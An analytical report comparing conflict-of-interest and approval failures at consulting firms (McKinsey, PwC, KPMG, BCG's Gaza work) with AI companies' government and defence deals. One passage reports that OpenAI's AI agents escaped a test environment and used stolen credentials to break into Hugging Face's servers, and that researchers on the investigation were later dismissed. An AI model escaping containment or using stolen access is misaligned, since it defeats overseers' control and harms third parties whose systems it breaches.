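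Owning more than half of a company is a natural threshold because a majority shareholder can usually choose the directors. The threshold is easy to state, but applying it takes some judgement, as these invented customers show.

| Customer | Above 50 per cent? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Beijing company | Yes | None, if the customer is honest |
| A firm with two Chinese corporate owners holding 30 per cent each | Yes, if Anthropic adds the stakes together | The owners may have nothing to do with each other |
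| A Dubai firm, 60 per cent owned by a holding company that is itself 60 per cent Chinese-owned | It depends on the method | Multiplying the stakes gives 36 per cent, but there is majority control at each step |
| A firm whose Chinese shareholder owns 49 per cent and picks the board | No | Only the rule's broader wording about control would exclude it |
| A German hospital-bed maker that a Chinese group has bought | Yes | The customer is probably harmless |
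| A Saudi state-owned AI company | No | Saudi Arabia is a supported country |

The Saudi example shows that the ownership rule's effectiveness depends on which countries are on its list. Anthropic's argument about legal pressure applies to Saudi Arabia too, because a company in Riyadh would find it hard to refuse the country's rulers.

A company can get under the threshold by selling a few shares or using a nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf. The evasion reported so far has used simpler methods. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Group and other Chinese companies had found ways to use Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud, disguised internet connections and account workarounds among the alleged methods. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic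 tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Anthropic was stepping up detection in response.

By October, brokers were reselling Anthropic access to individuals and firms inside China. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants were in this business. An ownership test can't catch the brokers' customers, because they never fill in a form. Anthropic has to look for signs of reselling in how people use their accounts, such as one account serving far more people than its owner could employ.

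Tighter enforcement also affects people who pose no threat. Anthropic's updated policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bases eligibility on where a user lives and who owns a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. If these reports are accurate, Anthropic may be treating nationality as evidence of residence, which would be unfair to, for example, a Chinese student living in Paris.

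Anthropic could reduce this harm by accepting other proof of residence and by letting excluded companies ask for a human review. The German bed maker, for instance, could show that its Chinese owner has no access to its systems. Evaders could exploit these exceptions, so Anthropic would need to limit them to services it hosts itself and can cut off. It would also have to withhold access until the review was finished, whereas McKinsey began working with Trillian before it had finished vetting the firm.

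## Checking for conflicts of interest and misuse of confidential information

A consulting firm might advise both a transport ministry on its state railway and the company that makes the trains. The ministry wants a low price and the manufacturer wants a high one, so the firm has a conflict of interest and may soften its advice to one client to please the other. The firm also knows how much the ministry is willing to pay, and could hint at this to win more work from the manufacturer. Such misuse of confidential information can occur even when the clients' interests don't conflict, because what one client tells the firm may help it sell to the other.

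Advisory firms are especially exposed to both risks because clients, such as ministries, hire them partly for what their consultants learned at similar organisations. Consultants cannot forget that knowledge when they move to a new client. Firms usually respond by putting separate teams on clients with opposing interests, telling each client about the overlap, and signing confidentiality agreements.

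### McKinsey, Purdue and the drug regulator

McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, from 2004 to 2019. In 2013, McKinsey proposed to "turbocharge" sales, partly by sending sales staff to doctors who already prescribed a lot of the drug. For much of the time it advised Purdue, McKinsey also worked for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and monitors their safety. A US House committee reported in April 2022 that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time.

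The FDA's contracts required McKinsey to disclose possible conflicts, and the agency relied on the firm to do so. McKinsey did not tell the FDA about its work for Purdue, although a partner seeking more of that work in 2014 had told Purdue that the FDA was a client. McKinsey says it had nothing to disclose because it advised the FDA on organisation and operations, never on particular drugs. That may be true, but one job concerned the office that monitors drugs after approval, and an opioid maker has an obvious interest in how closely its drugs are monitored.

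McKinsey says an internal wall stops its consultants from sharing client information. Responsible Statecraft's *The McKinsey consulting scandal you might not have heard about* describes how the wall failed in 2018, when McKinsey let consultants who advised Purdue comment on a draft memo for Alex Azar, the incoming health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. McKinsey cut words such as "crisis" and "epidemic" from the memo as hyperbole, in a year when opioid overdoses killed more than 46,000 Americans.

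The people who asked for comments may simply have wanted the firm's opioid experts to check the draft. But much of McKinsey's opioid expertise came from working for Purdue, so the wall should have kept out the colleagues best qualified to help.

The disclosure rule was weak in a different way, because it left McKinsey to decide whether the interests of the FDA and Purdue conflicted while the firm was earning fees from both. A better rule would have required McKinsey to name every client that the FDA regulated and let the agency decide which ones created a conflict. The FDA later said it would not give McKinsey any more contracts, and in 2024 the firm agreed to pay $650 million to end the federal case over its work for Purdue.

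### PwC Australia and the Treasury's tax plans

In the mid-2010s, the Australian Treasury was writing laws to stop multinational companies from shifting their profits abroad. It consulted Peter Collins, who led PwC Australia's international tax practice. Collins signed confidentiality agreements and then passed what he learned to colleagues. PwC used the information to offer American technology companies ways around a law that took effect in January 2016.

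In late 2022, the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, banned Collins for two years and found that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest. In May 2023, a Senate committee published emails showing that the information had reached dozens of people at the firm.

The agreements required Collins to keep the information secret but gave the Treasury no way to check whether he did. His colleagues were best placed to notice a breach, but they stood to earn fees from what he told them. The tax office noticed in 2016 that companies were restructuring suspiciously quickly, but it said that tax secrecy law limited what it could tell the Treasury. The Treasury therefore went on trusting PwC even though the tax office suspected it.

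PwC later disposed of its government consulting arm. The Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025) records that PwC proposed 47 reforms in September 2023 and agreed in April 2024 not to bid for new federal work until at least December 2024.

The Treasury could have avoided much of the risk by publishing its draft plans, because Collins would then have had no secret to sell. Publication would also have given companies longer to prepare ways around the law, but PwC's clients got that advantage anyway. The Treasury could also have consulted only people without commercial clients, but few of them would have known as much as Collins about how multinationals avoid tax.

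### KPMG Australia

Both KPMG Australia leaks concerned audits, in which a company pays an outside firm to check its accounts. KPMG had audited the property company Lendlease for nearly seventy years. In June and August 2023, KPMG partners accessed Lendlease board documents describing audit proposals from two rivals, EY and PwC, according to People Matters' *What the KPMG Australia scandal reveals about leadership, culture and corporate accountability*. On 10 October, seven people from KPMG's audit business met to prepare a colleague, Kim Lawry, for a bid to audit the bank Westpac, and someone showed them Lendlease material on a screen.

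Accountants Daily's *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence* describes a scorecard that Senator Deborah O'Neill raised at a parliamentary hearing in August 2026. It contained Lendlease's ratings of the EY and PwC bids and its comments on their teams. Lawry reportedly photographed it on her phone. Such a scorecard would help anyone competing with EY or PwC for another audit, because it shows where a customer found them weak.

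The second leak concerned Optus, a telecoms company. KPMG had an "ethical divider" between the staff who held Optus's information and the team bidding to audit its larger rival, Telstra. KPMG's chairman, Martin Sheppard, admitted to parliament in June 2026 that unredacted information had passed through the divider (Claims Journal, 2026). Deloitte won the Telstra audit, so the information may have helped KPMG little.

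A whistleblower had raised the allegations inside KPMG by mid-2024. KPMG investigated them itself, hired one law firm to review its investigation, and later hired another to investigate the conduct directly. KPMG Australia's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services KPMG update* (2026), dated 14 May, concluded that the allegations "have not been substantiated", but admitted that staff had wrongly shown a client's document on screen. About five weeks later, Sheppard confirmed the Optus leak.

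KPMG could truthfully say that lawyers had reviewed the matter. But LawFuel's *What Does the KPMG Scandal Means for Law Firms and Internal Investigations* (2026) reports that Jane Harvey, a partner at the first law firm, Ashurst, told the inquiry that KPMG had not asked it to investigate the whistleblower's claims directly. Ashurst had worked from an account written by KPMG's own deputy general counsel, and Accounting Times' *KPMG legally advised that no further action was needed* quotes the firm's warning that it had "not independently verified" that account. The second firm, Allens, did investigate the conduct and found the Optus evidence.

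Allens also concluded that the Lendlease document was not particularly sensitive and had given KPMG no competitive advantage. This counts in KPMG's favour, but a client is entitled to confidentiality whether or not anyone profits from a breach. Lendlease learned of the allegations only in May 2025, a year after the whistleblower raised them. Andrew Yates, who resigned as chief executive over the Optus evidence, said he had never told Optus about the complaint.

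The Australian government took the leaks as a warning about its own dealings with the firm. The Department of Finance's *Procurement of goods and services from KPMG* (2026) announced that KPMG would not bid for new federal work from 16 June until 30 September, and that officials should not accept it as a subcontractor. The department later extended the pause to 31 October. KPMG then agreed to continue the pause on revised terms after accepting the findings of Ian Watt, who reviewed the firm for the government, according to KPMG Australia's *Action Plan* (2026). It has also appointed its first independent chair and adopted a new confidentiality policy.

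### McKinsey in China and at the Pentagon

McKinsey's work for Chinese state bodies and the Pentagon raises the same concerns about conflicts of interest, but there is no public evidence that information passed from one client to the other. The US Defense Department was among the firm's top clients from 2018 until early 2020. Around the same time, McKinsey had 19 state-owned clients in China, according to Bogdanich and Forsythe's book.

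The book's clearest example is from 2016, when McKinsey was advising China Communications, the state company that built artificial islands in the South China Sea. That year it was also studying how the US Army could spend less on maintaining ammunition factories. Responsible Statecraft adds that the firm has worked for a US Navy weapons centre whose products the United States might use in a war with China.

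A leak of American military secrets would be the most serious harm, but a careful firm could probably prevent one. A less obvious risk is that partners who hope for more Chinese business might avoid advice that would anger Beijing, perhaps without noticing. The Pentagon could allow for this if it knew about McKinsey's Chinese clients, but the firm keeps its client list secret.

In December 2022 President Biden signed a law intended to strengthen and clarify the rules on conflicts of interest among federal contractors. McKinsey has since withdrawn from part of its Chinese business. The Irish Times reported in 2025 that the firm had told its mainland offices to stop consulting on generative AI, even for multinationals, and that it now focuses in China on multinationals and Chinese private firms. Someone familiar with the decision attributed it to growing scrutiny in Washington. The withdrawal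 was costly because generative AI had become central to consulting work. A consultant at an American rival said their firm was still doing AI work for Chinese clients that Washington had not blacklisted.

### What the Pentagon and AI companies tell each other

The broad prototype contracts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were designed to let both sides share sensitive information. Under provisions that Biddle obtained, the companies may receive data for testing models on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In turn, they brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff also join officials in simulated crises.

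There are good reasons for this. A company cannot build a useful tool for moving supplies without knowing what the army moves, and officials cannot plan well if they don't know what next year's models will do. But the companies are also advising a customer on how much of their own product to use. They also learn the customer's plans before competitors outside the programme do, a smaller version of the advantage Bain had when it knew about the SARS tender in advance.

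PwC broke its agreement by using the Treasury's secrets for business. Misuse is harder to define in the Pentagon's case because it wants the companies to make some use of what it tells them. Its briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". Suppose a company learns in a briefing that the Pentagon expects to need software for coordinating hundreds of drones, then builds such a product and offers it to a Gulf state. The company would have kept the briefing secret but still used one government's confidential information to seek business from another. An agreement that only requires secrecy would not prevent this, so the contract should also specify which products the company may build with the information and who may buy them.

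The Pentagon wants the companies' risk forecasts partly to "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees a conflict of interest in this, and adds that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. An official who fears a race will probably want to buy sooner. A company that warns its model is too unreliable to choose targets could lose a sale.

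Khlaaf also dismisses the companies' warnings about existential risk as speculative and self-serving. This goes too far, since many researchers with no product to sell share the concern. The network break-ins she cites against OpenAI and Anthropic also count partly in their favour, because both companies disclosed them. But a company that is sincere about one danger can still fail to disclose others, so officials need a way to find out about those too.

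In the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data to check systems that suppliers treat as proprietary. They report that it has sharply cut its own work on testing weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. With fewer testers of its own, it will depend more on what the companies choose to report.

The federal government also makes policy on the companies that advise it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies while they pitched ideas to keep federal contracts coming. Members of Congress attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In the opioid case, McKinsey advised the FDA while another client, Purdue, sold opioids. An AI company that advises officials on AI safety is both the adviser and the seller, as if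 Purdue itself had advised the FDA.

The officials whom the AI companies advise can at least see the companies' conflict of interest, whereas McKinsey did not disclose its conflict to the FDA. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide these matters could reasonably say that the Pentagon has weighed the conflict and accepted it. That argument applies to the officials who signed the contracts, but it is weaker for Congress and the voters, because the contracts became public only after a lawsuit and the government blacked out much of the text.

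### One supplier for rival states

American AI companies have avoided the most obvious version of McKinsey's China problem by not selling in China. But many countries that can buy their models are rivals of one another. Suppose the defence ministries of Greece and Turkey, NATO members that have long disputed territory in the Aegean, bought the same model. The supplier could keep their files apart, give each its own engineers, and promise never to train the model on either country's data. Most AI companies already make a similar promise to business customers by default.

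Those measures would prevent the kind of leak that happened at KPMG, but they would not remove every conflict. If Greek officers found that the model misread certain ship movements, the supplier would have to decide whether to correct the fault for Turkey too. Correcting it for both would let Turkey benefit from Greek testing. If the supplier corrected only the Greek version, it would knowingly leave a customer with a defective military tool.

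Supplying the same model to two rival militaries also creates a danger even if the supplier behaves well. Each country could experiment on its own copy to find reports or images that fool the model, then use them against the other. Consultants who advise two rival armies can be discreet, but a supplier cannot stop one customer from studying a product that the other also uses. The supplier could train a different version for each military, but versions built from the same base model would probably share many weaknesses.

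The Pentagon's contracts also create a problem for foreign customers. Google agreed to brief American officials on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". If an AI company learned about such tactics partly by monitoring its own services for misuse, a foreign ministry using those services might wonder whether its own activity could appear in a briefing. The supplier may not intend to report on a friendly government, but relations between states change. Foreign customers therefore need to know in advance what the supplier must tell the American government, just as the FDA needed to know who else was paying McKinsey.

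### Which consulting remedies carry over

Some remedies work better for AI companies than they did for consultants, mainly those that a computer system can enforce. Remedies that depend on splitting or suspending a business work less well.

| Remedy | Use in consulting | Use for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | People at McKinsey and KPMG worked around them | Good for stored data, because the system can block access and log attempts. Less good for engineers who move between customers |
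| Disclosure of other clients | McKinsey judged for itself what to disclose | Good, if the company lists all its government customers and investors |
| Confidentiality agreements | PwC's partner ignored his | Useful if they also cover what the company may build and sell |
| Dropping one of the rival clients | McKinsey pulled back from the Chinese state | Already common for China, but hard to apply to every regional dispute |
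| Selling the government arm | PwC did this after its scandal | Poor, because both halves would still depend on the same model |
| Pausing new contracts | Australia did this with PwC and KPMG | Weak, if existing subscriptions continue |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and the least intrusive. It also respects a government's right to decide, since officials who know about a conflict can still accept it. But the 2022 law on contractors' conflicts may not help much. The Pentagon has favoured contracts called other transaction agreements, which generally fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, and it used them for Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 awards. These agreements cut red tape, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals". The Pentagon would probably have to write the conflict rules into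 each agreement.

Separate teams cannot make risk forecasts impartial, because everyone in the company gains if the model sells. The forecasts therefore need the independent assessment that Khlaaf wants. KPMG's experience suggests that the terms of the assessment matter as much as who does it. An assessor asked only to review the company's report could end up in Ashurst's position, checking an account without seeing the facts behind it. The assessor would need access to the model and the company's failed tests, permission to design its own tests, and the right to report directly to the Pentagon and the relevant committees of Congress. Few outsiders have both the security clearance and the technical skill, so the job might have to go to a government testing body that does not answer to the officials buying the models.

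Suspending a supplier that breaks the rules would be harder. Australia's pause on KPMG exempted existing contracts, including options to extend them, and software that departments already licensed from the firm. This made sense for a firm that mostly sells staff time, because agencies could keep their accounts running while KPMG lost new business. But an AI company mainly sells software licences, so a pause that exempted those already in use would barely reduce its government revenue. Removing the exemptions could leave soldiers without software they rely on. To make the threat of suspension credible, a government would need to have a second supplier's model ready in advance.

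## Who approves the work, and how approval was bypassed

At a large advisory firm, several people usually have to agree to a job before it starts. The partner who found the client describes the work, the fee and the risks. The head of the partner's practice (a group of partners who specialise in one industry or kind of work) decides whether to support it. Risk staff check the client and the proposal, and send the hardest cases to a risk committee, like the one at McKinsey that turned down Trillian. Any of these reviewers can stop the job, but they mostly know only what the partner has told them.

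BCG works in much the same way. Its *2025 Annual Sustainability Report* describes case teams, the consultants on each job, as the firm's "active first line of defense" against risk. Senior partners review riskier jobs, and the chief risk officer can take serious matters to an Audit and Risk Committee. Rich Lesser, BCG's chair, said in his February 2024 *Testimony before the United States Senate* that the firm applied "consistent standards" to whom it worked for and on what topics. Eight months later, partners in BCG's Washington office began a project that got past most of these checks.

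### BCG and the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation began handing out food in Gaza in May 2025, with American and Israeli backing and outside the United Nations aid system. American security contractors staffed its four sites and Israeli forces guarded them. Israel said this arrangement was necessary to keep aid from Hamas. The UN and other aid groups refused to take part, arguing that the scheme militarised aid and forced people from their homes. By early July, Israeli forces had killed more than 400 Palestinians trying to reach the sites, according to Gaza health officials.

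BCG's work began in October 2024 as a free feasibility study for Orbis, an American security contractor. The fullest account is the Financial Times' *BCG modelled plan to 'relocate' Palestinians from Gaza*, which draws on nine people familiar with the project. They said Orbis chose BCG because of Phil Reilly, a former CIA officer who worked for Orbis and also advised BCG's defence practice part-time. Two partners in that practice, Matt Schlueter and Ryan Ordway, led the work. Reilly then founded Safe Reach Solutions, which ran security for the aid sites, and so became BCG's client. He stopped advising BCG in December.

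The social impact practice, under Rich Hutchinson, covered the consultants' unpaid hours, allocating more than $1 million in several instalments. BCG also set what it called guardrails. The one described to the Financial Times kept consultants from the Middle East or Israel off the project to avoid accusations of bias, but did nothing to protect the people who would have to collect the food.

In March 2025 Schlueter's team moved to paid work for McNally Capital, the private equity firm that owned Orbis and had taken an interest in Safe Reach Solutions. The contract was for eight weeks and more than $1 million. The team, some of whom were based in Tel Aviv, planned how to move supplies to the sites and assessed bids from construction and security contractors. In May McNally extended the contract by two months, which raised BCG's planned fees to about $4 million.

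The team also built a financial model of postwar Gaza for some of the scheme's Israeli backers. In one scenario a quarter of the population, more than 500,000 people, would leave with packages worth $9,000 each, and three-quarters of them would never return. In the model, moving a Palestinian abroad cost $23,000 less than supporting them in Gaza during reconstruction. Someone who knew the work told the Financial Times that the 25 per cent was only a placeholder and that the plan involved no coercion. That defence is weak, because people whose homes are in ruins and who depend on a blockaded food supply cannot choose very freely whether to leave.

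BCG withdrew the team from Tel Aviv on 25 May, the day before the first site opened, and decided not to collect the money it had invoiced. It asked Schlueter and Ordway to resign on 4 June. On 10 July it removed Hutchinson and the chief risk officer, Adam Farber, from their posts, although both remained senior partners serving clients, according to Consulting.us's *BCG demotes two senior leaders amid damage control efforts for Gaza project* (2025).

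### What the rest of the firm knew

When a British parliamentary committee asked BCG for a timeline and the names of its clients, the firm replied in its *Letter from Boston Consulting Group relating to activities concerning Gaza* (2025). Reuters' *BCG says some of its staff circumvented its controls in Gaza work* (2025) quotes the letter's main findings, which came from a review by the law firm WilmerHale. BCG told the MPs that staff had "circumvented" its approval processes and that their disclosures about setting up the foundation were "incomplete, inaccurate and/or untruthful". A partner built the relocation model after the risk officer had told him not to take on such a project. His team discussed the model on Signal, a private messaging app, and did not keep the messages.

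The table sets BCG's version beside what people familiar with the work told reporters.

| Part of the work | BCG's account | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid phase | A partner misrepresented it | Hutchinson funded it in several instalments, and Farber assessed it early on |
| Paid phase | A partner started it without authorisation | Risk staff approved travel, the job had a project code, and Schlueter spoke to Farber that March |
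| Relocation model | The lead partner defied a clear refusal | Schlueter told colleagues that the McNally contract already covered it |
| Fees | BCG took none | BCG had planned to bill about $4 million |

BCG's account is most convincing on the relocation model. Nobody has reported that its senior leaders knew about the model before late May, and the team's use of Signal suggests that they wanted to keep it quiet. The account is weaker on the paid phase, because several parts of the firm handled it. BCG circulated an internal list of staff working more than 70 hours a week, which included members of the Tel Aviv team. A manager reading that list would have learned that the project existed but not what it was for, and fairly junior people may have approved the travel. Still, Schlueter discussed the work at a meeting of the social impact practice in Paris in mid-March, so he can hardly have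 kept the whole project secret.

In July 2025 BCG blamed two partners, but by October BCG (2025) was attributing the work to individual misconduct "enabled by unwarranted process exceptions, gaps in oversight, and misplaced trust". Someone usually has to grant a process exception, but BCG has not said who did, and it refused to publish WilmerHale's findings. The October announcement also named Amyn Merchant as the new chief risk officer. Merchant had chaired the Audit and Risk Committee since 2020, so he knows BCG's controls well, but he also led the committee that was supposed to oversee them during the Gaza work. Only the full review could show whether that committee missed anything.

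BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, also denied that the firm had endorsed or profited from projects related to Gaza, according to Arab News' *Why BCG's involvement in Gaza marks an all-time low for consulting firms*. But Middle East Eye's *BCG 'paid over $1m' for Gaza maritime aid project* cites a Financial Times report that a private American scheme to ship aid to Gaza had paid BCG over $1 million in the same period. Both can be true only if Schweizer meant just the foundation and the relocation model, or if BCG made no profit on the shipping work.

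### Why the checks missed it

The reviewers depended on the partners for their facts. Schweizer told former employees that Schlueter and Ordway had given the firm the impression that several governments and aid groups backed the scheme, the Financial Times reported. The risk team could have checked this by calling a few aid agencies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that BCG had pitched its own models for Gaza to the UN before turning to the foundation, so it had people to ask. A client-acceptance policy should require at least one important fact to come from someone other than the partner, particularly when the partner's case depends on who else supports the job.

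BCG also seems to have reviewed the unpaid phase less strictly. Its reforms began with the approval process for social impact work, which now has reviewers from around the world and revised criteria for judging clients. Firms tend to be less strict about free work because no one stands to earn a fee by cutting corners. But BCG gained the knowledge and contacts that led to the paid contract during the free phase, much as Bain did during its half-price first phase at the South African tax agency. Another BCG practice paid for the hours, so Schlueter's team risked little of its own budget.

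Nobody reviewed the project again as it changed. It began as a study for Orbis and became a business plan for two new organisations, then a paid contract with a private equity firm. When aid groups declined to supply food, the consultants started planning to buy it themselves. One team member warned that Safe Reach Solutions could not manage such a complex operation and that the project was moving away from humanitarian principles. After friction with the client, she left the project against her wishes, the Financial Times reported. If any change of client, payer or task had restarted the approval process, several of these steps would have needed a new review. Such a rule would also have defeated Schlueter's argument that the McNally contract covered the relocation model.

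Partner pay makes these problems worse, because a partner who describes a risky job candidly may lose money by it. BCG has not published what Schlueter or Ordway stood to gain, and they may have been motivated more by belief in the scheme. A firm could still reduce the temptation by giving partners no credit for paid work that grows out of a free job until someone else has reviewed it. It could also stop drawing its risk chiefs from the partnership. Farber went back to client work after losing that post, and a risk officer who expects to do the same has a reason to stay on good terms with the partners who control the accounts. However, an outsider would know less about the business and might be easier to fool.

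Under its new charter for humanitarian work, BCG will not support aid delivery on the front line of active conflicts, and it promises oversight independent of the delivery team (BCG, *Our humanitarian response efforts*). The charter would probably have excluded the work in Tel Aviv, but it might not have excluded the first study for Orbis, which a partner could honestly have described as program design, a task the charter allows.

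### Who says yes at an AI company

AI companies publish less about who approves a government contract than BCG does. Anthropic makes exceptions for government customers when it judges the safeguards adequate, but its usage policy does not name the person or committee who decides. There seems to be no public account of who approves such exceptions at OpenAI, Google or xAI either. This matters more than it would at a consultancy, because one exception can change what a model will do for an entire department.

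The people most likely to get around the rules are also different at AI companies. At BCG, partners a few levels below the top kept information from their superiors. In AI, chief executives lead the largest government deals. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's November agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Dario Amodei personally made the case for Gulf investment at Anthropic. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive can check a salesperson's deal but will find it very hard to block the chief executive's, and only the board has clear authority to do so.

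These deals can also be made too quickly for careful review. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's. Altman said a few days later that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", although he said he had been trying to calm the dispute. OpenAI then revised the signed agreement, so it could presumably have taken a few more days to review it before signing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

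OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of new models. Their published work concerns how dangerous a model is, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither group's main job is to ask which ministry should have the model. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders all report to its head of safety. The article also reports that OpenAI dissolved three earlier safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026.

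A board can be useful without approving every contract. It could receive a quarterly list of the governments the company serves, the exceptions it has granted, and who granted them. For secret work, one or two directors with security clearance could see the details. BCG's Audit and Risk Committee already gets quarterly summaries of staff complaints. But a high-level summary can leave out the one project that matters, so the list should name each customer.

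Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to use AI has little reason to object to this. The board would check that the company knows what it has agreed to, and it might well approve everything the Pentagon asks for.

### Staff who object

Because employees do the work, they sometimes notice what formal reviewers miss. BCG forbids reprisals against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and names exclusion as one form of reprisal. The consultant who lost her place on the Gaza project may have had other disagreements with the client, so it is not certain that the firm broke this rule. But colleagues who saw her go may still have concluded that she was removed for raising a concern. Staff and former employees were outraged when the work became public, according to Middle East Eye's *Senior partners at BCG 'step down over Gaza humanitarian controversy'*, but BCG had already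 left the project by then.

Employee protests have rarely changed which clients a consultancy serves. The McKinsey consultants who objected to the firm's immigration work were only reminded who they worked for. In 2021, more than 1,100 McKinsey employees signed a letter about the firm's work for heavy polluters, and its leaders replied that they could do more good by continuing to advise them. Junior consultants are fairly easy to replace, and most leave within a few years.

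AI researchers are scarcer than consultants, which gives them more power. The 2018 protests over Project Maven are probably the clearest staff success in either industry, although Google has since dropped the pledges they won. In April 2024 Google also fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's two limits on military use, but OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within days.

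Staff can only object to work they know about. A consultant in Tel Aviv could see whom the project served, but an engineer who trains a general model may never learn that an army uses it to choose targets. If the model runs on a classified network, most of the supplier's employees have no right to know how it is used. Staff protest is therefore least effective against the uses that worry people most.

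There are good reasons to deny employees a veto. Nobody elected Google's engineers, and a government cannot plan its defence around what they will tolerate from year to year. These are much weaker reasons to ignore staff, whose objections can contain useful information, as the warning about Safe Reach Solutions did. A company can take an objection seriously and still go ahead.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

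In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

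OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not disclosed what the three did.

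In a four-page letter on 8 October, the researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

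*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each of them also described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

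OpenAI may be right about some or all of this. PwC's leak of Australian tax plans shows why an organisation must punish people who pass on secrets, and a good cause does not entitle an employee to ignore the rules. As Wang describes it, her case has nothing to do with METR, so the three dismissals may have had different reasons. But the KPMG affair shows why outsiders should not simply accept an employer's account of its own investigation, and OpenAI has published even less than KPMG did.

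The company has faced similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired two researchers over alleged leaks, one from an AI safety team, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In early 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. None of these cases proves retaliation, but in each the public has only the company's reason and the employee's denial.

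The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if they were justified. OpenAI has not explained which disclosures broke its rules, so employees who deal with METR have to guess what is safe to share and will probably share less. OpenAI could reduce this harm without revealing secrets by telling its staff exactly what they may give an auditor. It could also let an independent investigator examine the evidence against the three and report to the board's safety committee. METR could help, since it knows what Korbak sent.

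## Limiting how the work is used, and seeing whether the limits hold

A consulting firm cannot take back a report it has handed over, and it can rarely see how the client uses it. McKinsey, for example, had to investigate who had received its slides on Saudi tweets.

An AI company can do more. It can limit use by contract and stop the service if a client breaks the terms, build refusals into the model, and keep records of use. These tools work much better together, because a company that keeps no records will seldom notice a breach of contract.

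### The "any lawful use" instruction

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo on 9 January 2026 that gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Other parts of the memo weakened the checks inside the department. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. He also named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend.

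The law leaves many uses unrestricted. Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys commercial data containing Americans' personal information. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) lists social-media posts and concealed-carry gun permits among the records the Pentagon can already collect. Most citizens used to escape attention because it cost too much to hire people to read all these records, but a model could read them all.

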